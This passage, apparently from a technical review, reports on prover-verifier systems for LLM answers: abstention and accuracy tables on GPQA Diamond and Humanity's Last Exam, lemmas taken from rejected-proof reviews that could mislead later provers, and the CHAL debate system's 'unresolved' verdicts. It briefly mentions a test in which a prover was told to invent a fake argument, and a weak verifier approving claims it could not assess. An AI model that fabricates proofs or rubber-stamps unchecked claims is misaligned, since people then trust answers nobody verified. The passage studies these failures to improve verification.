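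A system could reach 100% accuracy on its reported answers by answering one easy question, so the table also gives the share of questions answered. The results are for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In the second row, the verifier had to raise at least one challenge before it could accept an answer.

| Method | Share answered | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Wrong answers given per 100 questions | Model calls |
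|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, verified by Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 12 | about 3 |
| The same, with a compulsory challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 7 | about 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, eight answers that all agree | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4, verified by GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 1 | about 3 |

The verifier's verdict clearly separates better answers from worse ones. But with the same prover, checking whether eight independent answers agree did better than the compulsory challenge on both accuracy and the share of questions answered. The deliberation used fewer calls than the agreement check, and some of them went to the smaller Haiku model.

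The best method also depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and abstaining scores zero. Per 100 questions, GPT-5.4 with its verifier and Sonnet with the compulsory challenge would both score about 39, even though GPT-5.4's reported answers were almost eight percentage points more accurate. Requiring eight answers to agree would score about 47, while answering every question with the most common of those eight would score 33.

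Agreement and deliberation catch partly different errors. All eight answers agreed on 142 questions, but the agreed answer was wrong on 12 of them. Also requiring the verifier's acceptance would have removed eight of these errors and withheld 27 right answers, leaving 107 questions, or 54% of the test, with an accuracy of 96.3%.

A verifier can also reject too many answers. When the small model Gemini Flash-Lite verified answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system answered only 57% of the questions. Of the answers it reported, 97.3% were right, but so were 90.7% of those it withheld.

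On harder questions, the answers a weak verifier approves can be less accurate than the ones it doesn't. Sedoc and colleagues also tested their system on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge across many fields. With Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the system answered 31% of the questions. Only 15.2% of those answers were correct, compared with 22.3% of the answers it withheld. They suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, the system answered 52% of the questions, and 59.0% of those answers were correct, compared with 31.0% of the answers it withheld.

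Calculating this gap requires knowing which answers were right, though the paper describes the loss of the gap as a warning sign that doesn't require known answers. A developer would need a set of solved questions of similar difficulty to find out whether a verifier's approval is evidence that an answer is right.

### Keeping criticism without losing its meaning

Criticism can mislead later agents if a system saves it without its context. VIVA LA VIDA kept a library of lemmas (small results its provers could reuse), which a model extracted from proof attempts and the verifiers' reviews. Of the 93 lemmas added during the three runs, 24 came from reviews of proofs the panel had rejected.

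One of them gives 4/9, not 5/8, as the solution of p = 1/2 − p/8. The arithmetic is correct, but the verifier wrote it to expose a mistake in a failed proof. The library doesn't record that the equation came from that proof, so a prover could mistake 4/9 for an established fact about the problem.

The extractor kept a statement only if the source both stated and proved it, and this rule worked well on bad proofs. Xu and colleagues checked eight attempts from an earlier test in which the prover had been told to invent an argument. The extractor had taken an average of 0.25 lemmas from each, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. A correction in a verifier's review easily passes the same rule, because the verifier proves it.

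Later provers saw these lemmas. Of 1,469 answers from the library, 174 cited at least one of the 24. Of those 174, 168 went to the GPT-5.4 run, which shared the library but had produced no reviews of its own. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this misled any prover. To find out, they would have to repeat the search without the lemmas from reviews. The 69 other lemmas weren't verified either, since the panel never approved a proof.

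The simplest remedy is to extract nothing from reviews, but that throws away anything useful in them. Xu and colleagues also suggest labeling each lemma with the argument it helped refute, and showing that label whenever a prover retrieves the lemma.

Unresolved disputes need a label too. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a debate system in which each agent keeps a structured record of its claims, evidence and open questions. When one agent challenges another's claim, an adjudicator scores both sides from 0 to 1. A side wins if it leads by at least a set margin, and otherwise the verdict is "unresolved". With a margin of 0.1, scores of 0.62 and 0.57 would leave the dispute open.

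If the challenge succeeds, the defender must weaken its position. If the dispute is unresolved, the defender must add an "uncertainty" entry that points to the disputed part of its record, and it can resolve that entry in a later round. The entry doesn't lower the claim's strength score, so a claim can have a high score while several disputes about it remain open, and readers need to check both the score and the uncertainty entries.

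Giovannelli and Kent tested CHAL with OpenAI's o4-mini on contested questions such as whether free will exists, so they had no right answers to measure accuracy against. They also didn't test what the uncertainty entries contribute. Changing the adjudicator's standard from logic to ethics changed which side came out ahead, which is a reason to save the standard with each verdict.

The same kind of record would also work for a factual check. If the loop in the Krakatoa example reached its limit before the checker found the Royal Society's report, the reader could see from the open entry that nobody had confirmed the distance.
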